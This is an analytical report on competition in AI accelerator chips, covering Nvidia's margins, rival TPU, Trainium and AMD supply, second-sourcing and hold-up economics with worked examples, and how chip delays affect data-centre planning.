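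Anthropic isn't a typical customer, however. Google and Amazon have invested in it, so their engineers have strong reason to help it succeed. Anthropic also keeps buying Nvidia capacity. Between May and October 2026, it signed deals worth up to $120.5 billion for computing on SpaceX's Nvidia GPUs, according to Forlini.

Anthropic has committed to far more capacity than it has received. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that it owes Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver. Parekh counts a further $161.2 billion of five-year leases on TPU systems supplied through Broadcom. Leases worth $321.4 billion, covering all types of infrastructure, had not yet begun on 30 June, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next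 to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The investment site inter.capital notes that about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs are due only from 2027. Amazon has delivered more of its capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running for Anthropic at one Indiana site by October 2025.

Google has gone further than Amazon in selling to outsiders. Its cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, said sales of TPU systems contributed meaningfully to growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026), but Google did not say how much they brought in. Reports on the newest deals also lack detail. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* gives no price or quantity, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) presents the purchase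 as part of an effort to add computing power quickly. Oracle will start offering TPUs in 2027, but the companies have disclosed neither capacity nor pricing, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026).

Amazon sold no Trainium systems for other companies' data centres in 2026. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, first raised the possibility on the second-quarter earnings call (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). By late November Amazon was testing the chips in data centres it does not run, and TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the start of direct sales. Until then, customers have to rent Trainium from Amazon. OpenAI has contracted to rent two gigawatts of capacity.

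Large contracts make alternative suppliers look stronger than deliveries do. According to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed contracts for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and 16 gigawatts of AMD and Broadcom chips as of July. Yet OpenAI still did most of its computing on Nvidia hardware, and the Broadcom chip had not shipped in volume.

### A roadmap the supplier will keep

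A buyer who ports its software to a new chip expects to use several generations of it, so the supplier's record matters. Google has the best record among the alternative suppliers, having designed TPUs with Broadcom since 2014. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft's first Maia chip never ran AI services at scale. Its successor arrived about six months late, partly because OpenAI asked for design changes. In 2024, Intel cut its shipment target for the Gaudi 3 accelerator by more than 30%. Tesla closed its Dojo training-chip project in 2025 after years of development. An outside customer who had tuned its models for a chip like that would have lost everything it spent on porting.

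Even strong chip programmes run late. When Amazon announced Trainium4 in December 2025, it was due in late 2026 or early 2027, but a year later the date had moved to the second half of 2027. AMD's latest chip, the MI455X, did ship in volume in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks running, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). AMD's customers plan to install about three gigawatts of its chips in 2027, and its chief executive, Lisa Su, says AMD already knows which data centres the chips will go to.

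### Signs of slow adoption

That was AMD's best quarter ever, with data-centre revenue up 97% to $8.5 billion, but server processors grew faster than accelerators. Su said that sales of server processors more than doubled, both to cloud companies and to other businesses, so the rest of the division, which is mostly accelerators, must have grown by less than 97%. Analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to nearly double over about the same period, from a base many times larger, so AMD probably gained little ground. Su expects Helios shipments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter.

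Research papers show even less movement away from Nvidia. Air Street Press counts how often AI papers mention particular chips. Based on figures up to June, it projects about 49,300 mentions for 2026, 91% of them for Nvidia's chips. Mentions of AMD's chips would nearly double, from 251 to 472, but would still be under 1% of the total and less than half the number for Apple's. Mentions of TPUs would fall by 7%, even though TPU shipments grew rapidly that year.

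Mentions of chips in papers are a better measure of where researchers gain experience and publish code than of market share. TPU mentions have fallen, but the companies that use the most TPUs publish little about their best models. Papers also lag well behind purchases. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, still gets more mentions than the H100 and H200 together. A company without its own kernel engineers depends on the experience and code that researchers share, nearly all of which is for Nvidia chips. This makes porting to other chips more expensive for the buyers who can least afford it.

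## How a second supplier affects chip prices

Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% for most of 2026, even though Google began delivering TPUs to outside customers and AMD shipped its first full racks that year. Economic theory gives good reasons to expect a second supplier to lower prices, but some of those reasons apply only when the main supplier has spare chips.

### Hold-up

Hold-up is a supplier's power to raise prices after a customer has made investments that pay off only with that supplier. With AI chips, it would happen like this:

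1. A company compares chips before it has committed to any of them. Suppliers have to compete for its business, so it gets good terms.
2. It chooses one chip and spends money on things that are useful only with that chip. Engineers tune its software, and builders fit the power and cooling to that supplier's racks.
3. A few years later, it needs the next generation. It can't get its setup money back, so the supplier can raise the price until starting again with another chip would be cheaper.
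4. A careful company sees this coming. Back at step 1, it asks for a lower price, builds less or doesn't build at all.

The price rise in step 3 moves money from one company to another, but the caution in step 4 can prevent data centres from being built, so the supplier loses sales too. The supplier would like to promise low prices for later generations, but customers have little reason to believe that promise, and a contract can't easily fix the price of a chip that nobody has designed yet.

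*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) showed that a monopolist can earn more by committing in advance to face a rival once customers have adopted its product. This can happen when customers face large setup costs and expect the monopolist to raise prices after they adopt. If setup costs are small, the monopolist can typically earn just as much without the commitment.

A simple example with invented numbers gives both results. A customer needs one chip now and an upgrade in three years. Each chip costs $10,000 to make and does work worth $60,000 to the customer, who also has to spend $30,000 on setup before using the first one. (Interest is ignored here.)

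Without a rival, the supplier will charge the full $60,000 for the upgrade, so the customer expects to gain nothing from it. The first chip alone has to justify the setup cost, so the customer will pay at most $30,000 for it. The supplier makes $20,000 on the first chip and $50,000 on the upgrade.

If the supplier has licensed a rival, competition will push the price of the upgrade down to $10,000. The customer expects to gain $50,000 from the upgrade, so it will pay up to $80,000 for the first chip. The supplier makes its entire $70,000 profit at the start. The customer pays $90,000 for the two chips in both cases.

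The result changes if setup costs $80,000. Without a rival, the customer would take the first chip only if the supplier paid the customer $20,000. No supplier could offer that to everyone, because people would take the money and not use the chip. There is therefore no sale. With a licensed rival, the customer will pay up to $30,000 for the first chip, and the supplier makes $20,000.

| | Setup costs $30,000 | Setup costs $80,000 |
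|---|---|---|
| Highest price for the first chip, no rival later | $30,000 | –$20,000 (no sale) |
| Supplier's total profit, no rival later | $70,000 | $0 |
| Highest price for the first chip, rival later | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| Supplier's total profit, rival later | $70,000 | $20,000 |

In this example, the second source changes when the customer pays or, if setup is expensive, whether the customer buys at all, but it never lowers the customer's total bill. The supplier takes the whole gain only because in the example it starts with all the bargaining power. A supplier that had to compete for its first sale would share the gain with the customer.

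### When the worry is quality

A customer may also worry that the supplier will become slow or careless once it has the order. In *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, Shepard (1987) modelled a market where a contract can fix the price of a product but not its quality. A single supplier can't credibly promise high quality, so customers buy less. Licensing a competitor forces both companies to compete on quality, which makes the promise believable and increases demand. The extra revenue can make licensing worthwhile even if licensing raises the industry's costs. Shepard based some features of the model on the semiconductor industry.

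For example, suppose a chip is worth $60,000 to a customer with dependable delivery and support, and $40,000 without them. The chip costs $10,000 to make, and good service costs another $5,000. A lone supplier would skip the service after signing the contract to save the $5,000. Customers know this and offer only $40,000, which leaves a profit of $30,000. If competition from a licensed rival makes both companies provide good service, customers will pay up to $60,000, which leaves a profit of up to $45,000. The original supplier comes out ahead if, after price competition, it still earns more than two thirds of that $45,000, including licence fees.

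### How well the theories fit Nvidia

Nvidia's customers face large setup costs, as the work of moving software off CUDA shows. But Nvidia has not licensed any rival to make its chips, and its own customers developed the largest alternatives.

To a buyer who fears hold-up, a rival chip's compatibility with what the buyer has already built matters more than its origin. AMD's licensed 8086 was compatible, but a TPU can't run CUDA kernels, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia has to pay for setup again. Nvidia can therefore charge as much as the price of an equally good rival plus the cost of porting. The invented $140 million porting bill from the earlier example would let Nvidia charge an extra $14,000 per chip to a buyer of 10,000 chips, but only $140 per chip to a buyer of a million. Rivals therefore give the largest buyers good protection against hold-up, but small buyers much less.

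The other difference is that Nvidia has more customers than it can supply. In August 2026, its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling in the next fiscal year, but that supply would allow growth of only about 70% (FactSet, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Both theories explain why a company might invite a competitor to attract buyers, but a licensed rival would bring Nvidia orders it couldn't fill, and would probably need the same scarce parts.

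The theories fit Google better because it wants outside companies to port their software to TPUs, and those companies have reason to worry about what Google will charge them afterwards. Oracle's plan to offer TPUs in 2027 will give customers a second place to rent them, which should make porting feel less risky. This protects customers only partly, because Google still designs every TPU and can influence the price Oracle pays.

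Nvidia has also addressed the setup problem by securing land, power and buildings at SoftBank Energy's Portsmouth campus, which will house only Nvidia hardware. OpenAI will use the first 4.25 gigawatts, and FactSet's transcript describes several hardware upgrades over 20 years. OpenAI couldn't install its own Jalapeno chip there, which could expose it to hold-up, but Nvidia made the commitment to the site and would bear the cost if OpenAI left. Carrying part of the setup cost has a similar effect to the negative price in the example, without Nvidia having to pay customers to take chips.

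### The outside option

An alternative that the buyer never uses can still lower Nvidia's price, but the size of the reduction depends on what the buyer can do during negotiations.

The same GPU costs Nvidia $10,000 and is worth $60,000 to the buyer, so a deal creates a gain of $50,000. If Nvidia has chips to spare and the two companies are equally good at bargaining, they might split the gain evenly and settle on a price of $35,000.

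Now suppose the buyer has its own chips, which would earn it $20,000 from the same work. If they are already installed, the buyer can use them during the talks, while Nvidia earns nothing. The deal now adds only $30,000 to what the two companies would have without it. If they split that equally, each gets $15,000, and the price falls to $25,000.

The result is different if the buyer can use its own chip only by ending the talks for good. At $35,000, the Nvidia chip gives the buyer a gain of $25,000, more than the $20,000 it would get from its own chip. Nvidia knows the buyer would gain less by leaving, so the price stays at $35,000. If the buyer's own chip improved enough to give it a gain of $30,000, Nvidia would have to cut its price to $30,000 to keep the sale.

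These two cases give a buyer a reason to install some alternative chips even when Nvidia's are better. Google can run more of its work on TPUs while it waits for a better offer. A company that has only a chip design and a delivery date has a weaker threat, which may not affect the price.

Pricing rules also affect how many buyers benefit from a second supplier. Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of Nvidia's November call with investors, reports that Nvidia said it charges all customers the same prices and allocates chips based on whether their sites and funding are ready. If that is strictly true, any discount Google wins also goes to Oracle and every small cloud company.

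That would be good for buyers with no alternative, but it makes Nvidia less willing to give a discount. Epoch AI estimates that Google provided about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. At a 75% gross margin, losing all of Google's business would cost Nvidia profits equal to about 7% of that revenue, while cutting everyone's price by 10% would cost it 10%. On these numbers, Nvidia should accept losing Google rather than cut prices. Losing Microsoft, which provided 21% of the revenue, would cost Nvidia more than the price cut, unless it could sell Microsoft's chips to somebody else.

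### Discounts and concessions

There is little evidence of actual discounts. SemiAnalysis' price range for a Blackwell rack implies that the lowest price is about 9% below the highest, which fits poorly with Nvidia's description of its prices as uniform. In late 2025, SemiAnalysis also estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before deploying a single TPU. If true, this would be a striking example of a buyer getting a discount because it could buy elsewhere. But both figures are analysts' estimates, not prices that the companies have disclosed.

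Nvidia itself has disclosed several concessions that don't appear in the price of a chip:

- Some large customers with good credit have longer to pay. Nvidia now waits an average of 60 days for its money. At 5% interest, an extra 30 days is worth about 0.4% of the price.
- It has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs.
- It is supporting the credit of one lab for nearly 2 gigawatts of computing capacity.
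- It promises some smaller cloud companies a minimum income from part of a new data centre, which helps them borrow. In return, it gets a share of the revenue above that minimum.

Eastmoney puts Nvidia's guarantees at $118 billion in total. A company that wants to keep a uniform price could use this kind of help to favour a particular customer. The labs Nvidia has invested in include OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the strongest alternatives to Nvidia's chips. On the August call, an analyst asked why Nvidia was funding companies that were designing their own chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, replied that the labs would keep using Nvidia for much of their computing and that the investments were a rare opportunity.

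The full $50 billion is not necessarily a discount, because Nvidia gave nothing away if it paid a fair price for the shares it bought. Nvidia also helps small cloud companies that have no chips of their own and little bargaining power, which suggests that its main aim is to help customers who can't borrow enough. These deals make Nvidia's products easier to buy, and competition may have made Nvidia more generous, but Nvidia hasn't disclosed enough to distinguish this from ordinary sales financing.

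### What Nvidia's margin shows

Broad price cuts would reduce Nvidia's gross margin unless its production costs fell as well. The quarterly results from NVIDIA (2026), together with its forecasts, look like this:

| Period | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| Quarter to July 2025 | 72.4% |
| Quarter to October 2025 | 73.4% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 74.9% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 75.0% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 74.8% |
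| Quarter to January 2027 (forecast) | 71–72% |
| Year to January 2028 (forecast) | 72–73% |

Nvidia's margin rose by 1.4 points in the year to October 2026 while its quarterly revenue doubled to $115.8 billion, so there is no sign of a price war in that period. In its November filing, the company forecast a margin of 71–72%, which is more likely to reflect competition (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

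Nvidia attributes the pressure on its margin to memory costs. Kress told investors in August that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would go higher in 2027. She expected the margin to reach its lowest point in the quarter to January, then recover a little as Nvidia's price increases took effect. S&P Global (2026) also attributes the pressure to memory costs. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Huang said Nvidia was resetting expectations after absorbing cost increases.

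The arithmetic supports the explanation that higher memory prices reduced Nvidia's margin, though it can't prove it. At a margin of 74.8%, a product that sells for $100 costs $25.20 to make. At a margin of 71.5% and the same price, it costs $28.50, or 13% more. If memory were half of the production cost, which is only an assumption, a 26% rise in memory prices would account for that increase. For competition to explain the whole fall in margin, Nvidia would have had to cut its prices by nearly 12% with no change in costs, but it has been telling customers to expect price increases, often of more than 15%.

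Even after those increases, Nvidia expects a margin about two points lower than in October. It could in theory have raised prices further, and fear of losing customers may be why it didn't. But at a margin of 72.5%, Nvidia still makes more profit per unit than in October if its prices have risen by more than about 3%. If the price of the $100 product rose by 15%, Nvidia's profit would go from $74.80 to about $83.40, even though production would cost 25% more. If rivals had been strong enough to stop Nvidia from passing on its costs, its profit per unit would have fallen.

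The change to a new product may also explain part of the fall. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks combine processors, memory and networking, and Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, points out that these components have different cost structures. Nvidia publishes no breakdown, so the forecast fall of roughly three points can't be divided exactly. Memory probably accounts for most or all of it, and any share due to competition is probably too small to detect. Nvidia told investors in November that it was confident in its pricing but might adjust it later as competition changed, according to Eastmoney.

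Gross margin would also not reflect competition that leads to better chips instead of cheaper ones. Nvidia's revenue from each gigawatt of data centre has risen from about $25 billion with Blackwell to $40 billion with Vera Rubin, but Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin does up to 30 times as much work per megawatt. That is surely a best case, but even a threefold improvement would cut the hardware cost of a given amount of work by almost half. If Google's and Amazon's chips push Nvidia to improve its own faster, buyers gain and Nvidia can keep its 75% gross margin.

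### Why scarcity keeps prices high

When a product is scarce, its price depends on how much the last buyer to get one will pay. Suppose ten companies each want one chip. It's worth $60,000 to the company that wants it most, $57,000 to the next, and so on down to $33,000. If there are only seven chips, a price of about $40,000 will sell them all. The $10,000 it costs to make each chip doesn't affect that price.

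If a rival brings an eighth chip to the market, the price has to fall to about $37,000 to find another buyer. But if the rival made its chip with memory that Nvidia would have used, that chip replaces one of Nvidia's, so there are still only seven chips and the price stays at $40,000.

In practice, an eighth chip might not lower the price, because Nvidia seems to charge less than buyers would pay. Kress said in November that the rental price of Nvidia's B300 had risen more than 60% since launch, and that some customers were renewing contracts for older Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. Cloud companies that bought their chips before these increases are getting much of the benefit. If Nvidia charged $34,000 in the example, nine companies would want a chip and two would go without. With an eighth chip, only one would go without, and the price would stay at $34,000.

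It isn't clear why Nvidia charges less than its customers would pay. It needs them to buy the next generation too, and higher prices would give them more reason to design their own chips. Rivals may therefore already be holding prices down, although this effect can't be seen in Nvidia's margin. Nvidia may also have agreed its prices before the shortage got worse and now be raising them to catch up, as the increases planned for early 2027 suggest.

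Rising rental prices also help distinguish scarcity from hold-up. Under hold-up, customers already committed to a supplier would pay more than new customers, who can choose freely. New customers also pay the higher B300 price, which suggests that the shortage explains more of the increase than CUDA lock-in does.

The gap between demand and supply is large. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reports that Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the year to January 2028 from 70% to 75%. Nvidia expects revenue of about $424 billion in the current year, so 75% growth would bring in roughly $740 billion. If customers still want twice as much as this year, about $106 billion of demand for Nvidia's products will go unmet. That is slightly more than the combined annual revenue of Broadcom's AI chips and AMD's whole data-centre division at their latest quarterly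 rates.

This probably overstates how much rivals would have to add, because TPUs cost much less than Nvidia's chips for the same peak computing capacity, and customers in a shortage often order more than they need. Still, rivals would have to grow well beyond their current plans, without taking parts that would otherwise go to Nvidia, before Nvidia had chips left over. Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028.

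### From margins to the cost of compute

If supply did catch up, competition could have a large effect on chip prices, because so much of the price is profit. Suppose that a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, a gross margin of 75%. If competition reduced the margin to 60% and production still cost $25, the $25 would be 40% of the new price:

new price = $25 ÷ (1 – 0.60) = $62.50

The chip would be 37.5% cheaper. If chips make up half the cost of a data centre and nothing else changes, the cost of compute falls by half of that, or about 19%. The same budget then buys about 23% more compute, since 1 ÷ 0.8125 is roughly 1.23.

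The inputs are illustrative, and the table shows how the result changes with the margin.

| Gross margin falls from 75% to | Chip price | Cost of compute | Compute for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | –17% | –8% | +9% |
| 65% | –29% | –14% | +17% |
| 60% | –37.5% | –19% | +23% |
| 50% | –50% | –25% | +33% |

The fall in the cost of compute also depends on how much of that cost goes to chips. Nvidia estimates that it receives $40 billion of the $60 billion spent on each gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, but this includes revenue from networking and ordinary processors. If Nvidia had to accept a 60% margin on all of these products, the cost of compute would fall by 25% instead of 19%.

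Rising production costs would have the opposite effect. If the chip cost 13% more to make, as the forecast for January implies at unchanged prices, a 60% margin would mean a price of about $71. That is 29% below the starting price, and it would lower the cost of compute by about 15%.

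## How chip supply enters data-centre planning

Data-centre builders care about delivery dates as well as prices. A second chip supplier can be valuable even if it never lowers Nvidia's price, because a builder with an expensive site ready can buy from it if Nvidia is late. How valuable depends on how late in the project the builder can still change chips, and on whether a lack of chips is what is delaying the project.

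### The order of decisions

Power usually comes first because it takes longest. Fortune (2026) reports that 44% of data-centre leaders face waits of more than four years for a utility connection. Large transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site, take about 128 weeks on average in the US and three to five years for the biggest units, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*. *The Great Power Up*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, gives a shorter range of one to three years, which also covers turbines and engines for builders who want to generate their own electricity. Switchgear, the equipment that routes power and isolates faults, takes about a year according to Simple Thread's *The Equipment Doesn’t Wait for the Approval*, but some makers have sold nearly all their output through 2028.

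| Step | Typical time | Does it depend on the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Often more than four years | Only on total power |
| Large transformers | One to five years | No |
| On-site gas turbines, if used | Two to four years | No |
| On-site gas engines, if used | One to three years | No |
| Switchgear | About a year, sometimes much longer | Very little |
| Construction, up to one gigawatt | One to 3.6 years | Partly |
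| Cooling and power inside the halls | Fitted during construction | Yes |
| Chips | At least 16 weeks from processor to shipment | Yes |
| Installation | Weeks to months | Yes |

Many of these steps overlap, so their durations don't add up to the length of a project. But a company often commits to a site before the chips that will go into it are on sale. For example, Meta has agreed to lease data centres in Texas from 2028 and in Louisiana from 2029 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Nvidia and its rivals will have released new generations of chips by then.

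The data-centre items with long lead times are mostly the cheaper ones. Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of the cost of a data centre, according to Tom's Hardware, whereas chips and other short-lived equipment made up about three quarters of Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in July that the company could "late bind" its most expensive components, meaning decide on them near the end. Microsoft (2026) says that if demand weakened, it could slow processor purchases and change the timing of its buildings.

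Late binding also leaves a buyer time to choose another chip supplier, but less time in a shortage than in the fall in demand Hood described, when suppliers would have chips to spare. In a shortage, a buyer who waits until the building is nearly ready may find that other companies have already reserved the chips.

### What ties a building to one design

The land, the grid connection, the substation and the outer walls will serve any supplier's chips. The equipment inside the halls is less flexible.

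A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws about 120 kilowatts, more than ten times as much as a typical rack of ordinary servers. Air can't carry that much heat away from such a small space, so pumps push liquid through metal plates that sit on the chips. The builder has to decide how much coolant each rack will get, how warm the coolant can be and where the pipes will run. A hall designed for ordinary racks needs major work before it can take liquid-cooled ones. Builders can usually put less demanding racks in a hall designed for the most demanding ones, but they will have paid for cooling they don't use.

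Voltage can also tie a hall to one design. The current a rack needs is its power divided by its voltage, so 100 kilowatts requires 2,000 amps at 50 volts but only 125 amps at 800 volts. Lower currents need much less copper, which is why Nvidia plans to move its future racks to 800-volt direct current. Coinlive reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that large shipments of 800-volt equipment have slipped to 2028, while 400-volt designs are still on course to start in 2026. A builder who had planned a hall around 800 volts would have to wait, add converters or redesign the power supply.

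A few years ago, a buyer could switch suppliers by ordering different servers for the same racks. Now the main suppliers all sell complete racks. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) lists Amazon's Trainium3, AMD's Helios and Google's TPU systems as competitors to Nvidia's. These racks differ in shape (Helios is twice the standard width), so changing suppliers late can mean changing the floor plan, pipes and power connections.

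Builders can leave room to change chip suppliers by planning for several chip designs from the start. In October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, stressed the value of "fungible" data-centre assets in CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, mainly meaning capacity that could serve different regions, products and customers. Microsoft's designers also have to cater for at least three chip suppliers, because the company plans to be among the first clouds to install both AMD's Helios and Nvidia's Vera Rubin, and it already runs its own Maia 200 chips. SoftBank Energy's Portsmouth campus, by contrast, is all-Nvidia.

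### What companies have promised to buy

Large companies also limit their later choices by signing supply commitments, which are contracts to buy parts or capacity in future quarters that they can't drop without cost. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has the largest known total. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, takes these figures from its filing for the end of September 2026:

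| Alphabet's obligations | Amount |
|---|---|
| Purchase commitments, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights | $924.4 billion |
| Data-centre and energy leases that have not started | $130.5 billion |
| Backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment | $98.5 billion |

The guarantees cost Alphabet money only if the other companies fail to pay. The leases are mostly for buildings and energy, so they are weak evidence of which chips Alphabet will use. The $924.4 billion in purchase commitments includes chips. Servers and networking took about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, and the same share of the commitments would be about $600 billion. This is only a guess, because the commitments also cover electricity, video rights and parts for the TPU systems that Google sells to others.

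Alphabet signed most of these contracts recently. Its purchase commitments were $811 billion at the end of June, according to *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026). That was nearly $500 billion more than three months earlier, and about $200.7 billion of it was due within a year, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速！未履行采购承诺飙升至8110亿美元 算力扩张进入新阶段* (2026). So roughly three quarters of the June total was for deliveries more than a year away.

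Other companies have made similar but smaller commitments. Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, puts the total for big technology companies at nearly $2 trillion in August. Google and Microsoft had committed the most, and Google's $811 billion was about two fifths of the total. The total also includes $57 billion committed by Apple, which isn't a hyperscaler.

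These commitments seem to conflict with Hood's account of choosing chips late. Part of the explanation is that Google designs its own accelerators. Buyers of finished Nvidia racks can leave Nvidia to reserve the memory and packaging through its own large commitments, but a company with its own chip has to make sure its partners reserve them, often before it knows exactly where the chips will go.

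A long commitment to one supplier makes it harder to switch later, but a commitment to a new supplier can make that supplier credible. *Markets, Contracts, or Firms?* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2025) models a buyer and two possible suppliers, each of which must buy an expensive asset before producing anything. Having two suppliers means paying for the asset twice, but it stops either supplier from using its position to bargain for more. In the model, the buyer can encourage a supplier to invest just by announcing an intention to buy, even if the contract leaves most terms open. The buyer can also gain by subsidising both suppliers.

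In 2026, AMD already knows which data centres its 2027 chips will go to, so it can order parts with much more confidence than if it had to hope for customers after Nvidia sold out. This also leaves AMD with fewer chips to spare for a buyer who turns to it in an emergency.

### A second supplier as insurance

If a one-gigawatt data centre is ready on time but its Nvidia racks come six months late, the idle building costs about $0.75 billion, at the roughly $130 million a month used earlier for a $12 billion building. If the site would have earned $4 billion a year after paying for its building and chips, the owner also loses $2 billion of profit, for a total of $2.75 billion.

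If there is a 20% chance of such a delay, the expected loss is $550 million. Now suppose that another supplier could fill half the site immediately, with chips that are just as profitable. The builder would avoid half the loss whenever Nvidia was late, so having the alternative is worth:

20% × $2.75 billion × ½ = $275 million

This assumes that the alternative is never late for the same reason as Nvidia. If half of all delays come from parts that both suppliers need, such as high-bandwidth memory, the alternative helps in only half the cases and is worth $137.5 million.

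The alternative supplier's chips also have to be ready. With 16 weeks between processor and shipment, a builder who orders them only when Nvidia's racks fail to arrive will wait about four months at best. That would shorten a six-month delay by about two months at most. The table shows what the alternative is worth in each case.

| Share of delays that affect both suppliers | Alternative available at once | Alternative takes four months |
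|---|---|---|
| None | $275 million | $92 million |
| Half | $137.5 million | $46 million |
| Nine in ten | $27.5 million | $9 million |

The builder then has to subtract the cost of being able to switch. Half of a one-gigawatt site needs about $13 billion of servers and networking. A supplier with a long queue of customers won't reserve that much equipment for free, and a fee of just 1% would be $130 million. If moving the software costs $140 million, as in the earlier example, the total is $270 million, almost all of the $275 million that the alternative is worth in the best case. Designing the halls for two kinds of rack would also cost something. If that added more than about 2% to the price of the building, being able to switch wouldn't be worth the cost even if moving the software were free and there were no reservation fee.

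The calculation is much better for companies that already use both suppliers, such as Google, Amazon and Anthropic, because they have already paid for the software work. They can also move incoming chips between sites without asking a supplier to keep any in reserve. A company with ten sites spreads the software cost over all of them, but a delay at Nvidia might affect all ten at once, and the alternative supplier would then have to provide ten times as many chips as for a single site.

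A second chip supplier protects a data-centre builder against delay only when chips would otherwise be the last thing to arrive. A data centre opens when its power, building and chips are all ready. If the chips and the grid connection are both six months late, the late chips add no further delay, and a second supplier can't bring the opening forward. This situation must be common, because only about a third of the US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 was under construction when the research firm Sightline Climate counted it, according to Tom's Hardware.

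### Late deliveries in practice

Microsoft is the best-documented recent example of late capacity reducing spending. In October 2026, it cut its capital spending forecast for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries". The capacity was in GPU contracts with other cloud companies, and part of it moved to the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September, when it had expected to spend over $50 billion. That shortfall is about as large as the cut for the year, which suggests that Microsoft doesn't expect to catch up before January.

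The spending fell because Microsoft counts some leases, called finance leases, as capital spending. The $175 billion forecast was partly a result of accounting. In July, Microsoft began to assume that its buildings would last 25 years instead of 15, which lowered the forecast by moving more future leases out of capital spending, without any change in its plans. The October cut, by contrast, reflects spending that Microsoft postponed rather than cancelled.

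Microsoft did not name the companies that were late. 信報's *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出*, a Hong Kong report, cites The Information as saying that one of them was IREN, which is building a site in Childress, Texas. Microsoft has agreed to pay IREN $9.7 billion over five years, or about $160 million a month, for servers there. It isn't clear how much of the $5 billion was due to IREN.

The reported causes of the delays have little to do with a shortage of GPUs. IREN blamed a customer's design revision and supplier scheduling, which could include late chips, though IREN didn't say so. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* cites a CNBC report that Microsoft had asked for better networking equipment, which moved the start of some services to January or February. AMD or Google chips would not have helped with a customer's change to the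 network, and installing them in a building designed for Nvidia racks would probably have taken longer than waiting.

Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, reports that Microsoft cancelled a data-centre project in Britain with the cloud company Nscale. 信報 attributes the decision to a delay in connecting the site to the grid. By November, Microsoft was reviewing projects with IREN, Nebius and Nscale and dropping some that it considered risky, according to EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible*. It was looking for more dependable landlords, which means a second source of data-centre space rather than of chips.

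Microsoft also managed well without the missing capacity. Its Azure cloud business grew 48% in the quarter, compared with a forecast of about 45%. Hood had said in July that Microsoft was getting more work out of its existing processors and could almost immediately sell any capacity it freed up. Over the previous year, the company had also cut the time between a GPU's arrival and its first use by nearly half in its largest regions. Such improvements use equipment a company already has, so they are often a faster way to make up for a late delivery than ordering chips from another supplier.

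Nvidia's next large rack, Kyber, is a clearer test because the late product is Nvidia's own. Kyber puts 144 GPUs in one cabinet and was due to house the Rubin Ultra chips planned for 2027. SemiAnalysis reported by early July 2026 that Kyber had slipped to 2028. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* attributes the delay to a hard-to-manufacture circuit board, a large one that connects the trays of chips. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact but did not say whether it meant the original dates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026).

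SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had prepared a temporary alternative to the delayed Kyber rack but dropped it after customers objected. That leaves Oberon, the type of rack Nvidia already sells. For a company with Nvidia software and halls designed for Oberon, more Oberon racks are the easiest substitute for Kyber. A rival product therefore has to be better than Oberon as well as available before Kyber.

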